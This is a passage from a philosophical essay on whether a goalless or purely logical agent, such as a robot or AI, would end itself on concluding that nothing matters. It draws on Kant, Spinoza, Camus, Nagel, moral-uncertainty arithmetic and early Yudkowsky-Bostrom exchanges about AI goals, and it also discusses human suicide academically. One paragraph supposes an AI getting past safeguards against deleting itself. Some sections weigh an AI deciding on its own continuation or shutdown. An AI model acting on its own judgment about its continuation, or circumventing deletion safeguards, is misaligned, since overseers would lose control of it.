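| Exit the program | The robot switches off |

All three robots reasoned in the same way, so logic can't explain why they acted differently. The difference comes from a line of code that somebody wrote beforehand, like the tie-breaking rule of an indifferent utility maximiser. Even the third robot switched off automatically, much as a kettle does when the water boils, rather than deliberately ending itself.

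An agent can also die from inaction without choosing death. A robot that has to drive to its charger will run out of power if it stands idle, though one plugged into the wall can stand idle for years. *External Conditions, Internal Rationality* (MacLean-Evans, 2023) quotes a human example from Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher. Spinoza granted that a man in the position of Buridan's ass, equally drawn to food and drink, would die of hunger and thirst, even though he had no wish to die.

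On the Extropians list, Brown proposed an AI with a single arbitrary goal that would stop by default once it had achieved that goal. The AI would lack full self-awareness and couldn't rewrite itself while running. On 7 December 1998, Yudkowsky replied with a passage from Eluki Bes Shahar's novel *Archangel Blues* and asked whether this was what Brown was looking for. In the passage, Archangel hurts a machine called Archive because he thinks he can break its will. But Archive has "a what-it-does, not a will", and breaking that would only leave him with a broken machine.

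If Archive lost its "what-it-does", it would not gain a wish to end itself. But Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a machine like this that was both useful and predictable. An AI might need goals and subgoals to break a problem into parts, and a fairly small search might then lead it to goals its builders never gave it. He also thought it hard to separate goals from statements about goals, so an AI might acquire new goals even if its design had no place for them. This is a good reason not to rely on a default in a capable AI. But an AI that had acquired goals would have something to act for, so it would no longer be an example of an agent with only logic.

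### Can reason give reasons of its own?

Followers of Immanuel Kant reject Hume's claim that reason needs a passion to move anyone. Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which require people to take the means to their ends, from categorical imperatives, which bind every rational being whatever its ends are. According to Kant, people should act only on maxims they could will as universal laws. A maxim, such as "I will exercise in order to be healthy," states what someone will do and for what purpose.

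Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, thinks Kant gave desire too large a role by assuming that the motive for following a hypothetical imperative comes from a desire for the end. She replies that wanting to be healthy may make people want to exercise, but they have a reason to exercise only if they make health their end. They could have this reason without wanting to be healthy, for example if they had a duty to look after themselves.

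Korsgaard derives both hypothetical and categorical imperatives from what it is to act. To will an end is to set oneself to cause it, which involves taking the means. A cause must also operate according to some law, and if a rational will is free, nothing outside it can impose that law. The will must therefore give itself the law, and Korsgaard follows Kant in concluding that this law must be to act on principles that have the form of universal laws. She also holds that an agent can act on its knowledge that an imperative binds it, whatever it desires. If she is right, a purely logical agent could have motives.

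Such an agent also couldn't escape by refusing to choose. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a review of Korsgaard's 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, quotes her remark that "choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action". An agent that decides to idle would therefore need a reason for idling. This doesn't apply to the cleaning robot that waits because of a line of code, since it hasn't chosen to wait.

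The review praises the book but finds a weak point in its argument. Korsgaard holds that people can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need a principle for choosing. But they can also question that principle, and any further principle they use to judge it. Korsgaard replies that the questioning ends with principles that are part of what it is to act. The review objects that she can't assume such principles exist, because that is what her argument was supposed to show. In practice, people stop reflecting when circumstances force them to act. An idealised agent with unlimited time might never stop reflecting, in which case it would never act, even to end itself.

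### Would reason require the agent to end itself?

Even if reason can motivate an agent, the argument for self-termination works only if reason requires the agent to end itself. Reason may require agents to take the means to their ends, but that requirement applies only to an agent that has an end. An agent that had already decided to stop existing would have to take steps to do so, but the requirement gives it no reason to make that decision.

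The requirement to act on universal laws is more promising. Korsgaard distinguishes principles that could be laws for all rational beings, which are permissible to follow, from principles that must be laws because breaking them is impermissible. There seems to be no contradiction in a world where every agent follows the maxim "When all my goals are pointless, I will switch myself off to save energy", so the maxim may be permissible. It would be obligatory only if staying on were impermissible, but a world where every such agent stays on and idle seems equally free of contradiction, so this test seems to permit either choice.

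Korsgaard's account of action doesn't settle the matter either. She compares acting to building a house. Anyone who builds a house is trying to provide shelter, so a builder whose roof leaks has failed by the standards of building. These standards determine what makes a house good, but they give a builder no reason to keep building houses or to retire.

Kant argued that reason forbids suicide. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a man in despair after a series of misfortunes. His maxim is to end his life out of self-love if living longer is likely to bring more suffering than pleasure. Kant replies that the purpose of self-love is to promote life, so a system of nature in which the same feeling led people to destroy life would contradict itself. He adds that the man would be using himself merely as a means to escape suffering, whereas a rational being is an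 end in itself.

Kant's argument about self-love wouldn't apply to a machine that had no such feeling, and feelings may not have purposes in the way he assumes. His claim that rational beings are ends in themselves doesn't depend on feelings. If it is true, an agent that found all its projects pointless would still have its own capacity to reason to respect. A nihilist would deny that this capacity has any value, and so reject Kant's reason for staying alive, but would still need a reason for ending oneself.

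### Spinoza on self-destruction

Spinoza held that things tend to go on existing without needing a reason to. As Dağ explains in *Suicide of Rationality, Rationality of Suicide*, Spinoza thought that each thing, insofar as it is in itself, strives to persevere in its being. He called this striving *conatus* and regarded it as the essence of the thing. He argued that a thing's definition affirms what the thing is and doesn't deny it, so if we consider only the thing itself, we will find nothing in it that could destroy it. Its destruction must therefore come from outside.

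If Spinoza is right, no agent could end itself through reasoning that came from its own nature alone. But there seem to be counterexamples. Wallace Matson argued that the sun will destroy itself by using up its own fuel, and that a burning candle raises the same difficulty. Edwin Curley replied that something else lit the candle, so its burning away is the continuing effect of an external cause.

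A program whose last instruction deletes its own files is a similar case. Spinoza could reply, as Curley does about the candle, that the external cause is the programmer who wrote the instruction. But the programmer also wrote the instructions that keep the program running. If everything a programmer puts into a program counts as external, it's hard to say what the program's own nature is or what it would strive to do.

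Spinoza considered a nature suited to self-destruction in a letter of 1665, which MacLean-Evans quotes. He thought the idea contradictory, but added that someone with such a nature would be foolish to stay alive if he saw that he would do better by dying. An AI whose final goal is to shut down looks rather like such a being.

Scholars disagree about whether suicide could be rational on Spinoza's terms. Much of the dispute concerns the Roman philosopher Seneca, whom the emperor Nero ordered to kill himself. Spinoza wrote that Seneca accepted a lesser evil to avoid a greater one, and elsewhere that reason leads people to choose the lesser of two evils. Steven Nadler concludes that Seneca acted rationally. Nadler reads Spinoza as saying that people strive for greater power to think and understand, not merely for a longer life.

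John Grey objects that Seneca could have chosen death rationally only if he had an adequate idea of his own death, and according to Spinoza, the mind can't have an adequate idea of anything that excludes the existence of its body. MacLean-Evans replies that Seneca only had to compare what would happen to him before he died if he obeyed and if he refused. A reward-driven agent can choose between two fatal actions in much the same way.

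Dağ agrees with Grey that Spinoza leaves no room for rational suicide. One of Dağ's arguments is that a rational choice must benefit the person who makes it, and the dead can't benefit from anything or judge whether they chose well. This seems too strong, because people can rationally write wills whose effects they will never see. Dağ has better support in Spinoza's statement that people who do good out of fear, to avoid an evil, are not following reason. By that standard, Seneca's suicide was not rational if he acted out of fear, as Dağ believes. Dağ also argues that a person's circumstances, however bad, can still improve while the person is alive. MacLean-Evans defends Nadler's view, but draws the practical lesson that people should abolish the oppressive conditions that lead to such deaths.

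Whoever is right about Seneca, his case has little to do with pointlessness. He faced a tyrant who could make his death much worse, and even in Nadler's reading, this threat made his choice rational. If no outcome is worse than another for an agent, it has no greater evil to avoid.

### An agent without volition

An agent with no volition has no motive to terminate itself. People who describe a perfectly logical agent often add that it has no volition, as schopenhauer1 did in imagining an AI with intelligence but no will, and they may intend this to explain why it would switch itself off. But to switch itself off, the agent would have to issue a command, and perhaps get past safeguards against deleting itself, when it has no more desire to stop than to keep running.

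A wish to avoid doing anything pointless would give the agent a motive to stop, but then the agent would have volition. The defender could make the weaker claim that an agent without volition would stop acting. That is true of some designs, but such an agent would stay switched on until its battery ran down or somebody unplugged it.

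## What should an agent do if it is unsure whether anything matters?

An agent that is almost certain that nothing matters can still have a reason to prefer one action to another. The robot chaplain, for example, kept preaching because of a one-in-a-thousand chance that souls exist. Yudkowsky turned this reasoning into a general argument in February 1999, less than three months after he told Samael that nothing would stop an AI from turning itself off.

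Yudkowsky had claimed that an AI that reasons with probabilities will produce goals of its own, whatever goals it starts with. When Bostrom questioned this, Yudkowsky (1999) set out the steps for an AI that starts with no goals. Either at least one goal has a nonzero value, or every goal has a value of zero. The AI doesn't know the probability of each possibility, only that the two probabilities add up to 1. If every goal has a value of zero, all of the AI's choices are equally good, so this possibility gives it no reason to prefer any of them. If some goal has value, some choices may be better than others. The unknown probability that some goal has value multiplies the value of every choice by the same amount, so it can't change how the choices rank.

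Yudkowsky concluded that an AI can always act as if something matters. He distinguished this from assuming that something matters, because the AI may still think that very unlikely.

Suppose the probability that something matters is 0.01, and that if something does matter, action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 4. Then A has an expected value of 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 and B has 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, so the agent should choose A. If the probability is one in a million, the expected values are 0.00001 and 0.000004, and A's is still two and a half times B's. They are equal only if the probability is zero.

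The possibility that nothing matters doesn't have to be worth zero, as long as it is worth the same whatever the agent does. Adding the same amount to the value of both actions doesn't change how they rank.

People are often suspicious of arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, such as Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of heaven is supposed to outweigh everything a person gives up for it. Yudkowsky's argument gives less reason for suspicion, because the agent loses nothing by choosing A if nothing matters.

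Uncertainty about whether anything matters is a problem for step 2 of the argument for self-termination, which requires the agent to have concluded that all of its final goals are pointless. An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of this isn't indifferent, at least if its goal is to do whatever is worthwhile. But it may still have a reason to end itself, because it should switch itself off if that would be worth more than staying on in the case where something matters.

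### Interim goals

An AI that acts as if some goal has value still has to work out which one. Yudkowsky thought it could begin with general rules that apply to any goal, such as the rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. If the unknown goal has value, then thinking about it has value too, so the AI has something to do. Yudkowsky called this a trivial case, but thought it showed that an AI could acquire a goal without starting from one.

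He called these Interim goals, because they follow from what the AI knows and may change as it learns more. He contrasted them with Arbitrary goals, which programmers impose when they start the system. Programmers have to protect an Arbitrary goal with special code that the AI can't modify, but they can protect an Interim goal by explaining to the AI what is good about it and what might go wrong without it.

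Bostrom asked whether Yudkowsky would be satisfied if programmers gave an AI respect for human rights as a fundamental value, but left it free to think about morality and to change its values once it was intelligent enough. Yudkowsky said he would accept this as the outcome of a rational debate, but would be much happier if the goals were Interim ones. An AI that started with the goal of making humans happy would reason about that goal for itself, and would probably arrive at slightly different priorities. He worried that the conflict between the two versions of the goal might drive it insane.

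He also thought that an AI without any Arbitrary goals could still have a reason to be cautious. It might shut down if it made a mistake while altering its own code, but a mistake while altering its goals might lead to a catastrophe without limit. An AI that understood this would leave its goals alone until it was much less likely to make mistakes. Shutdown is the milder failure here, as it was in Yudkowsky's 1998 fail-safe design.

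### Do people already know some moral truths?

Yudkowsky had used an earlier version of the argument in December 1998 to conclude that people should bring about the singularity. One premise was that nobody knows what the objective morality is. Bostrom replied that people may not know all the moral facts in detail, but that probably everyone on the mailing list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun.

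Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he didn't know whether torture of this kind was right. He thought it at least 90 per cent likely that it was not, and said he would "cheerfully shoot such a torturer," but it was possible, for instance, that intensity of experience was the ultimate good. He conceded that his argument would fail if the premise was wrong, or if somebody found a radio message from aliens that contained the meaning of life.

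The premise that nobody has any idea what is valuable matters most for what the agent does next. If it is true, it makes some sense to build a superintelligence as soon as possible and leave the question to it. If people already know a few moral truths, they may have reasons to be more careful. For example, Bostrom felt fairly sure that a one-year delay would be worth it if it greatly increased everyone's chance of surviving the singularity. But the simple argument of 1999 doesn't need the premise. If torture is wrong, then something matters, and the agent can start by leaving out the possibility that nothing does.

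Bostrom's example doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to keep running. A machine that knows only that it must not torture anyone can obey by switching itself off. To have a reason to stay on, it would need to know something else, such as that it is good to stop other people from torturing.

### Wanting to go forward

Bostrom also objected that an agent might recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. Yudkowsky quotes him as saying that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Bostrom saw no reason this would stop being possible above some level of intelligence, and wanted programmers to build in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky thought programmers should make the AI look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of answers. But an AI that looks for correct moral answers and acts on them already has a drive that an AI without goals would lack.

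Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, made this objection more directly in a later discussion of Yudkowsky's design (Atkins 2000). She thought it inadequate to suppose that some goal has value and treat this as the only way to move forward. An AI that starts as a blank slate would first have to settle whether it wants to move forward at all, and what "forward" means. Evolution has given living creatures some urges of this kind, but a machine might not have them. She doubted that an AI's most basic goal would come from "pure reason" and suspected that programmers would have to build something in. Otherwise, the AI might become catatonic because it had too little at its core to generate goals that would keep it going.

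Atkins seems to be right. The calculation shows that A has a higher expected value than B, but an agent will choose A on these grounds only if it wants to do what has the higher expected value. An agent that didn't care whether its actions were valuable could get the same answer and have no motivation to choose A. Hume's merchant likewise adds up his debts only because he wants to pay them.

A defender of Yudkowsky's argument could accept this and give the agent a single final goal, to do whatever is worthwhile. The agent wouldn't need to know what that was. Many people seem to have a similar desire to do the right thing even when they aren't sure what it is. The argument then shows that an agent with this goal should act on any chance, however small, that something is worthwhile, but not how an agent with no goals could acquire one.

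### An argument without a direction

Even an agent that wants to do what is worthwhile may not be able to use the argument to decide whether to continue. Suppose the probability that something matters is again 0.01. The agent thinks that, if something does matter, its continued existence is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Ending itself is worth 0. Continuing then has an expected value of 0.01 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10)) = 0, so the two options tie, as they would if the agent were certain that nothing mattered.

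A slight imbalance breaks the tie. If the chance that continuing is good rises to 51 per cent, continuing is worth 0.01 × (5.1 − 4.9) = 0.002, and the agent should continue. At 49 per cent, continuing is worth −0.002, and the agent should end itself. The agent's doubt about whether anything matters doesn't affect which of these is correct, so it needs evidence about what is good, if anything is.

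An agent that is unsure whether anything matters may still have some reason to prefer one option to another. If it knows it can relieve pain, for example, it might reasonably think that pain is more likely to be bad than good. But someone who insists that no one knows anything about morality can't easily rely on this, and the less an agent knows about morality, the closer its options come to being tied.

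### How Yudkowsky gave the view up

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, an autobiographical essay from 2008, Yudkowsky describes his earlier "elaborate argument" that people could always reason on the condition that life has meaning. They could then disregard cases in which superintelligences didn't feel compelled to do anything. He abandoned the argument gradually, between about 2000 and some time after 2002.

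He says the mistake was to treat "right" as if it meant "supported by an argument that would compel any mind". If the two meant the same thing, a superintelligence that felt no compulsion would show that nothing was right, and that case could be ignored. But if they are different, something might be right and the superintelligence might still not care, a possibility Bostrom had raised in 1998.

Yudkowsky began to change his mind in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. At first he thought that if life was meaningless, it wouldn't be particularly right to respect their preferences. But he realised that these people had a motive to oppose his project and support one that would respect their wishes whether or not life had meaning. He thought the man funding his institute was probably one of them, and he didn't want to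 mislead him. So he began to work out how to write a fallback morality into an AI.

This thought is a serious problem for the argument, because it suggests that options may differ in value even if nothing matters objectively. Suppose A and B are two ways of building a superintelligence, and that A has a value of 10 and B a value of 4 if something matters. If nothing does, the people affected still prefer B, and an agent that shares their preference gives B a value of 2 and A a value of 0. With a 1% chance that something matters, the expected value of A is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.10, and that of B is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.02. The possibility that nothing matters no longer cancels out, and in this example it changes the choice from A to B.

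The sum makes sense only if the agent can measure what it wants and what is objectively valuable on the same scale, which it may not be able to do. An agent like the coffee robot avoids this problem because it wants its owner to have coffee whether or not coffee has objective value, so news about objective value doesn't affect its choices.

Yudkowsky gave up his old view gradually. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another 2008 essay, he recalls that in 2001 he still regarded the fallback morality as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Having a contingency plan made it easier to admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then a 20 per cent chance. In 2002 he still thought that his original plan might have worked. He later considered this slow retreat a mistake, because changing his opinion in small steps gave him time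 to repair his arguments and keep his strategy.

In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky says he had expected a superintelligence to work out what was right by reasoning about it, but had avoided asking where it would get a procedure for doing so. If he couldn't write one into the first AI, he had no reason to expect its successors to find one. His Interim goals face the same difficulty, because "Think about the valuable goal" is useful advice only to an agent that can recognise a valuable goal.

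### When value is undefined

Jacob Ross defends a similar argument in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006). He argues that unless people are certain of nihilism, they may ignore it when deciding what to do, however likely they think it is. But he distinguishes what he calls a uniform theory, under which all options are equally good, from nihilism as he defines it, under which no option is better than another or even equally good, because good and bad are illusions. Yudkowsky's argument leaves out this distinction.

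Yudkowsky's arithmetic works for uniform theories, which assign the same number to every option, but nihilism in Ross's sense assigns no numbers. The philosopher William MacAskill shows in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that this can make expected values undefined. In the example with actions A and B, the expected value of A would be 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (undefined), which is undefined. The expected value of B is also undefined, so the agent can't conclude that A is better.

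Lowering the probability of nihilism doesn't help. An undefined value multiplied by one in a million is still undefined, just as one error in a spreadsheet column spoils the total. If nobody can rule out nihilism completely, no option has an expected value. An agent in this position would be like the one that has no ranking between its options. Ending itself would be permissible, and so would anything else, even if it thought nihilism was almost certainly false.

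Ross avoids the sum by comparing reasons. He imagines that he can send a runaway trolley left or right. He gives a probability of 0.01 to a moral theory on which left is better and 0.99 to nihilism. His slight belief in the moral theory gives him a reason to send the trolley left. His belief in nihilism gives him no reason to send it right, since on that view neither choice is good or bad. The reason for going left is unopposed, so that is the rational choice.

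MacAskill thinks this rests on a dominance principle, which says that an agent should choose one option over another if some of the theories it believes possible favour that option and none favours the other. He argues that this principle is false because it can lead an agent to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In one of his examples, the leader of a world government is choosing between three policies and thinks any of three theories might be true.

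| What matters according to the theory | What it ranks | What it can't compare |
|---|---|---|
| Average wellbeing, but only between populations of the same size | A above B | C with A or B |
| Average wellbeing and the environment, with no way to weigh them | B above C | A with B or C |
| Total wellbeing and equality, with no way to weigh them | C above A | B with A or C |

One theory ranks A above B and the others do not rank the two, so the principle ranks A above B. For the same reason, it ranks B above C, and C above A. A leader who followed it could keep switching between the options at a loss, like the reader who kept paying to exchange her novels.

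The dominance principle can also override what looks like a much better reason. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident in a theory on which C is better than A by 100 points and B can't be compared with either. It gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory on which A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and A is better than C by 1 point. Weighted by confidence, the case for C over A is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99 points, and the case for A over C is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 points. But the principle ranks A above B and B above C, so an agent that follows it and avoids circular preferences can't choose C over A.

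### Can the agent still ignore nihilism?

These examples depend on theories that rank some options but can't compare others. Nihilism doesn't rank any options, so a defender of Ross could look for a narrower principle that covers nihilism and avoids the examples. The philosopher John Broome's definition of equality makes one possible. Roughly, Broome counts two options as equally good if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other. If nihilism is true, nothing is better or worse than anything else, so all options are equally good by this definition. The theories in the table don't treat their incomparable options as equal in this sense. For example, the first ranks A above B but not C above B, so A and C aren't equal.

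The narrower principle would apply only if every theory that doesn't favour an option ranks it equal, in Broome's sense, to the alternative. This principle lets Ross ignore nihilism without circular reasoning.

MacAskill later suggested a different solution, in which the agent first works out what each theory permits and then combines the answers. Suppose Terry is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 1 per cent confident in nihilism, and can either save a billion happy people or let them die. Utilitarianism requires saving them. Nihilism gives no reason against either choice, so it permits both. Terry is 99 per cent sure that saving them is required and 1 per cent sure that either choice is permissible, which clearly favours saving them.

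The agent should first ask what each theory permits. Otherwise it has to make up values for nihilism, which assigns none, and nothing limits the values it could choose. Suppose it is 1 per cent sure of nihilism and can save a billion people. If it assumed that, under nihilism, their deaths were better than their rescue by a trillion lives, the deaths would count for 0.01 × 1,000 billion = 10 billion, and saving the people would count for only 0.99 × 1 billion = 990 million. Asking first what each theory permits avoids this. It also works when nihilism is much more likely than the alternative, so an agent that is 99 per cent sure of nihilism should still follow the theory to which it gives the remaining 1 per cent. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses incomparability in the same chapter as fanaticism, the tendency of very unlikely theories with enormous stakes to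 determine a decision.

These solutions give an agent less guidance than they may seem to. A dominance principle applies only if no theory the agent takes seriously favours the other option. An agent that can't rule out theories on which its existence is bad will have reasons on both sides, and it can't use a dominance principle to weigh them. It then has to estimate how likely the theories are and how much is at stake, and those estimates may not favour either option.

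A more thorough nihilist might also reject the principle that you should choose the option with unopposed reasons in its favour. That principle is a claim about what people should do, so it isn't true if there are no truths about what people should do. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of this form of nihilism can be at most 1 per cent sure of the principle. Ross limits his argument to a milder nihilism, which denies that there are objective reasons but accepts that a person who believed in them would be rational to follow them.

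This objection affects what an artificial agent ought to do more than what it would do. A machine built to compare expected values can compare them without believing that it ought to. It might be 99 per cent sure that no rule of rationality is true and still act on the 1 per cent chance that one is.

### Is it rational to find out?

An agent that doesn't know whether anything matters might try to find out before it decides. Elliott and Isserow (2021), in *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, use a bet to illustrate why free information normally helps. Alice thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a ball in a box is red. She can decline to bet, or she can bet on red, winning $10 if she is right and losing $10 if she is wrong. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = $2. If an infallible oracle first offers to tell her the colour for free, she should accept, because she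 can then bet only if the ball is red, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = $6.

Elliott and Isserow think that Alice should probably refuse if an oracle offers to tell her whether moral nihilism is true. Alice loves a film with a twist, but only if she doesn't see it coming. If the oracle told her the plot for free, she would still lose the surprise. They argue that, in the same way, an ordinary person could lose something by learning whether nihilism is true, even if the answer is free.

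In Elliott and Isserow's main example, Alice is deciding whether to help her friend Bob carry a sofa upstairs. She believes that helping is right, and she would help even if morality were an illusion, because she likes Bob and doesn't want people to think badly of her. Doing what she believes is right also gives her what Elliott and Isserow call a warm fuzzy feeling, which could be a sense of achievement or anything else she values about believing that she has acted well. She would lose this feeling if she came to believe that no action was right.

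Alice gives nihilism a probability of 10 per cent. Suppose helping is worth 10 to her if morality is real, and 5 if nihilism is true but she doesn't know it. If she knows nihilism is true, helping is worth 4, because the feeling has gone, and not helping is worth 3. Without the oracle, she helps, and the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. With the oracle, she helps whatever she hears, and the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The information can't improve her decision and might spoil the feeling, so she should refuse it.

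The conclusion depends on what Alice wants. If she hated carrying sofas and helped only from duty, not helping might be worth 7 to her once she knew nihilism was true. Accepting the offer would then be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7, and she should accept. Elliott and Isserow acknowledge that some people are like this, such as a utilitarian worn out by her morality's demands. They also think philosophers may have enough professional interest in the answer to make it worth knowing. But they argue from psychological research that most people care about others and about their own reputations, so most people usually want to do what they think is right.

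Williams (2023), in *Moral Nihilism*, doubts that ordinary people would lose anything by learning that nihilism is true. He expects them to go on having the warm feelings. That seems plausible for many of these feelings, since Alice could still be proud of having been a good friend to Bob. If she kept all of that feeling, helping would be worth 5 whether or not she knew the truth, and both options would be worth 9.5. She would then have no reason to either accept or refuse the oracle.

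Both sides assume that a person who learned that moral nihilism is true would still have preferences. Alice, for example, carries the sofa upstairs even in the worst case. Elliott and Isserow consider nihilism only about morality and leave other claims about what people should do intact, so their argument doesn't apply directly to an agent that would stop caring about everything. Such an agent would have much more to lose than a warm feeling, as would the doctor who is offered a pill that would make him indifferent to everything.

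### Waiting before an irreversible step

An agent that might still discover something valuable has a reason to wait, because it can't act on later discoveries if it ends itself. In a 2018 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggests that humanity might similarly spend ten thousand years or more working out what is of value before it tries to settle the stars or build civilisation in one particular way. Humanity may last for billions of years, and ten thousand years is only 0.001 per cent of a billion.

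Consider again the agent that thinks there is a 0.01 chance that something matters, and that if it does, continuing is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Continuing and ending itself both had an expected value of zero. Now suppose the agent can spend a year studying the question and will then know whether continuing is good or bad. It will continue if continuing is good and end itself otherwise. If something matters, waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Multiplying by the 0.01 chance that something matters gives an expected value of 0.05, which is better than deciding immediately.

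The argument so far assumes that running for a year has no downside. If it has one, such as using electricity, the result depends on whether the downside counts whether or not anything matters, or only if something does. An agent that cares only about what is really worthwhile will ignore the electricity use if nothing is worthwhile. An agent that dislikes using electricity for its own sake will count it in full either way. The table shows the expected value of waiting for each kind of agent, compared with a value of 0 for ending itself at once.

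| Cost of running for a year | Cost counts only if something matters | Cost counts either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.0498 | +0.03 |
| 1 | +0.04 | −0.95 |
| 6 | −0.01 | −5.95 |

In the middle column, the agent should wait if the cost is less than 5, whatever the probability that something matters. In the last column, it should wait only if the cost is less than 0.05. An agent can therefore have a good reason to end itself rather than wait, but if it counts the cost whether or not anything matters, it still has saving electricity as a final goal.

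The study might also fail. Suppose waiting a year loses 1 unit of value, and the agent counts this loss only if something matters. If it has a chance r of finding the answer within the year, and otherwise learns nothing, waiting is worth 0.01 × (5r − 1). If it considers only the next year, it should keep searching only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. Delaney's correspondent made much the same judgement about another ten billion years of thought.

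Pausing may keep the option open while using fewer resources. A paused agent can't study anything, but somebody else might find the answer and wake it up. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of this, and storing the agent uses resources worth 0.1. If something matters, pausing is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.1 = 1.9. If the agent were certain to find the answer by studying the question, but this used resources worth 4, studying would be worth only 5 − 4 = 1, so the agent should pause and leave the research to others.

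## Is a pointless life, by itself, a reason to end it?

A machine might be able to pause until somebody finds out whether anything matters, but a person can't. Philosophers have asked more directly whether people should end their lives just because those lives have no meaning. Albert Camus and Thomas Nagel both thought human life absurd, and both answered no.

### Camus: two judgements that people run together

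Camus (1955), in *The Myth Of Sisyphus And Other Essays*, complains that people have confused the judgement that life has no meaning with the judgement that it isn't worth living. He finds "no necessary common measure" between the two, so a person can accept the first and reject the second. Inferring the second from the first requires a further premise, which Camus thought earlier writers had only pretended to have.

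Camus notes that hardly any of the thinkers who denied that life has meaning concluded that they should end their own, while many people who did end their lives were sure that life had meaning. This is only weak evidence that judging life meaningless is independent of judging that one should end it, because the thinkers may have failed to follow their own logic. Camus himself says that people acquire the habit of living before the habit of thinking, and that the body shrinks from annihilation whatever the mind concludes.

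Camus's main argument concerns what he calls the absurd, the conflict between people's desire for the world to make sense to them and a world that doesn't. The conflict requires both sides, and suicide removes one of them, which in his view evades the problem without solving it. He recommends "revolt", by which he means keeping the absurdity in view, giving up hope of resolving it, and living as fully as possible anyway. His model is Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a rock up a mountain again each time it rolls down.

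The weakest part of Camus's argument is its recommendation. He says that he has discarded value judgements, but he also says that revolt gives life its value and that nothing can replace twenty years of life and experience. He asks how anyone could seek the greatest quantity of experience without bringing back a scale of values. He answers that quantity depends on how aware people are of their lives, and that awareness makes the scale unnecessary. But this assumes that being aware is better than being unaware. Pölzler, in *Absurdism as Self-Help*, objects that Camus tacitly relies on evaluations he isn't entitled to, and proposes reading him as a writer of self-help. On that reading, Camus presumably offers advice on coping with absurdity rather than a claim about how everyone ought to live.

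*Camus and the question of suicide* (Onah, 2026) defends Camus by narrowing his claim. In this reading, Camus has no argument against suicide as such and shows only that it doesn't follow from meaninglessness. This also answers Herbert Hochberg's older objection that Camus derives a claim about what people ought to do from a claim about how things are. The reading is hard to reconcile with Camus's 1955 preface, which says that suicide "is not legitimate" even for people who don't believe in God. Still, the narrower claim is better supported, and it is enough to block the inference from meaninglessness to suicide. Hochberg's objection also applies to that inference, since "life has no meaning, so it should end" derives what somebody ought to do from how things are.

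Pessimists have rejected the inference too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide*, Schopenhauer thought the will's pursuit of its desires is endless and futile, but he condemned suicide. He thought the desire to end one's life came from the same striving, so acting on it would reaffirm that striving rather than free anyone from it.

### Nagel: if nothing matters, that doesn't matter either

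The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a shorter argument in his 1971 article "The Absurd". He argued that people can step back from their lives and see their concerns as arbitrary, but keep caring about them anyway. *Life Absurd?*, a book chapter on this view, repeats his example of a mouse. If a mouse became self-aware in this way, its life would become absurd, because it would have doubts it couldn't answer and purposes it couldn't give up.

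Nagel argues that if nothing matters, then that fact doesn't matter either, so it can't be terrible or a reason for anything, including despair. He also argues that if nothing people do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that today's efforts will have been forgotten. He ends by suggesting that people can approach their absurd lives "with irony instead of heroism or despair", where "heroism" refers to Camus.

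One objection, from the blog The Underground Thomist, is that if nothing matters, it makes no difference whether people live with irony or in despair, and if it does make a difference, something matters. This is a fair criticism of Nagel's preference for irony. But it doesn't support the argument that a meaningless life should be ended, because by the same reasoning ending it would make no difference either. Under Nagel's premise, as under a constant utility function, no option is better than any other.

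A more serious weakness is that "matter" has two senses here. Something can be of no importance to the universe and still be very important to somebody. A person who badly wanted life to have a cosmic purpose may be hurt to find that it has none, and it is little comfort to hear that the hurt has no cosmic importance either. Hamer (2026) argues in *A Hyporeflective Response to the Absurd* that if life is absurd because people can't help wanting something they can't have, they have some reason to lament this whenever they are confronted with it. Hamer adds that if nothing can be done about the absurdity, people may have reason to be less aware of it. Camus advised the opposite, but both are giving advice about how to go on living.

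### Cholbi: whether a person can see a point in the future

Michael Cholbi's *The Rationality of Suicide and the Meaningfulness of Life* (2022) probably makes the strongest case that meaning does bear on the question. Cholbi begins with psychological research. A 2019 review found that people who experience their lives as meaningful are less likely to think about suicide, attempt it or die by it. Researchers have found the same pattern among children, elderly people and soldiers. Cholbi warns that the studies measure meaning in different ways, as coherence, purpose or a sense that life is worthwhile. They also show only what influences people, and he wants to know what would give them a good reason.

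Cholbi doesn't think that the universe could supply a reason to die. He thinks Camus set the standard for a meaningful life too high, as if a life had to be indispensable to the history of the world. That standard would make every life equally meaningless. Nelson Mandela's life would have had no more meaning than that of Sisyphus, and nobody's life could gain or lose meaning as their health or relationships changed. Cholbi finds this hard to believe. The objection is weaker against Camus than Cholbi suggests, because Camus denied that meaninglessness gives anyone a reason to die. It is much stronger against anyone who tries to derive such a reason from nihilism, since the reason would apply equally to everybody, however well their lives were going.

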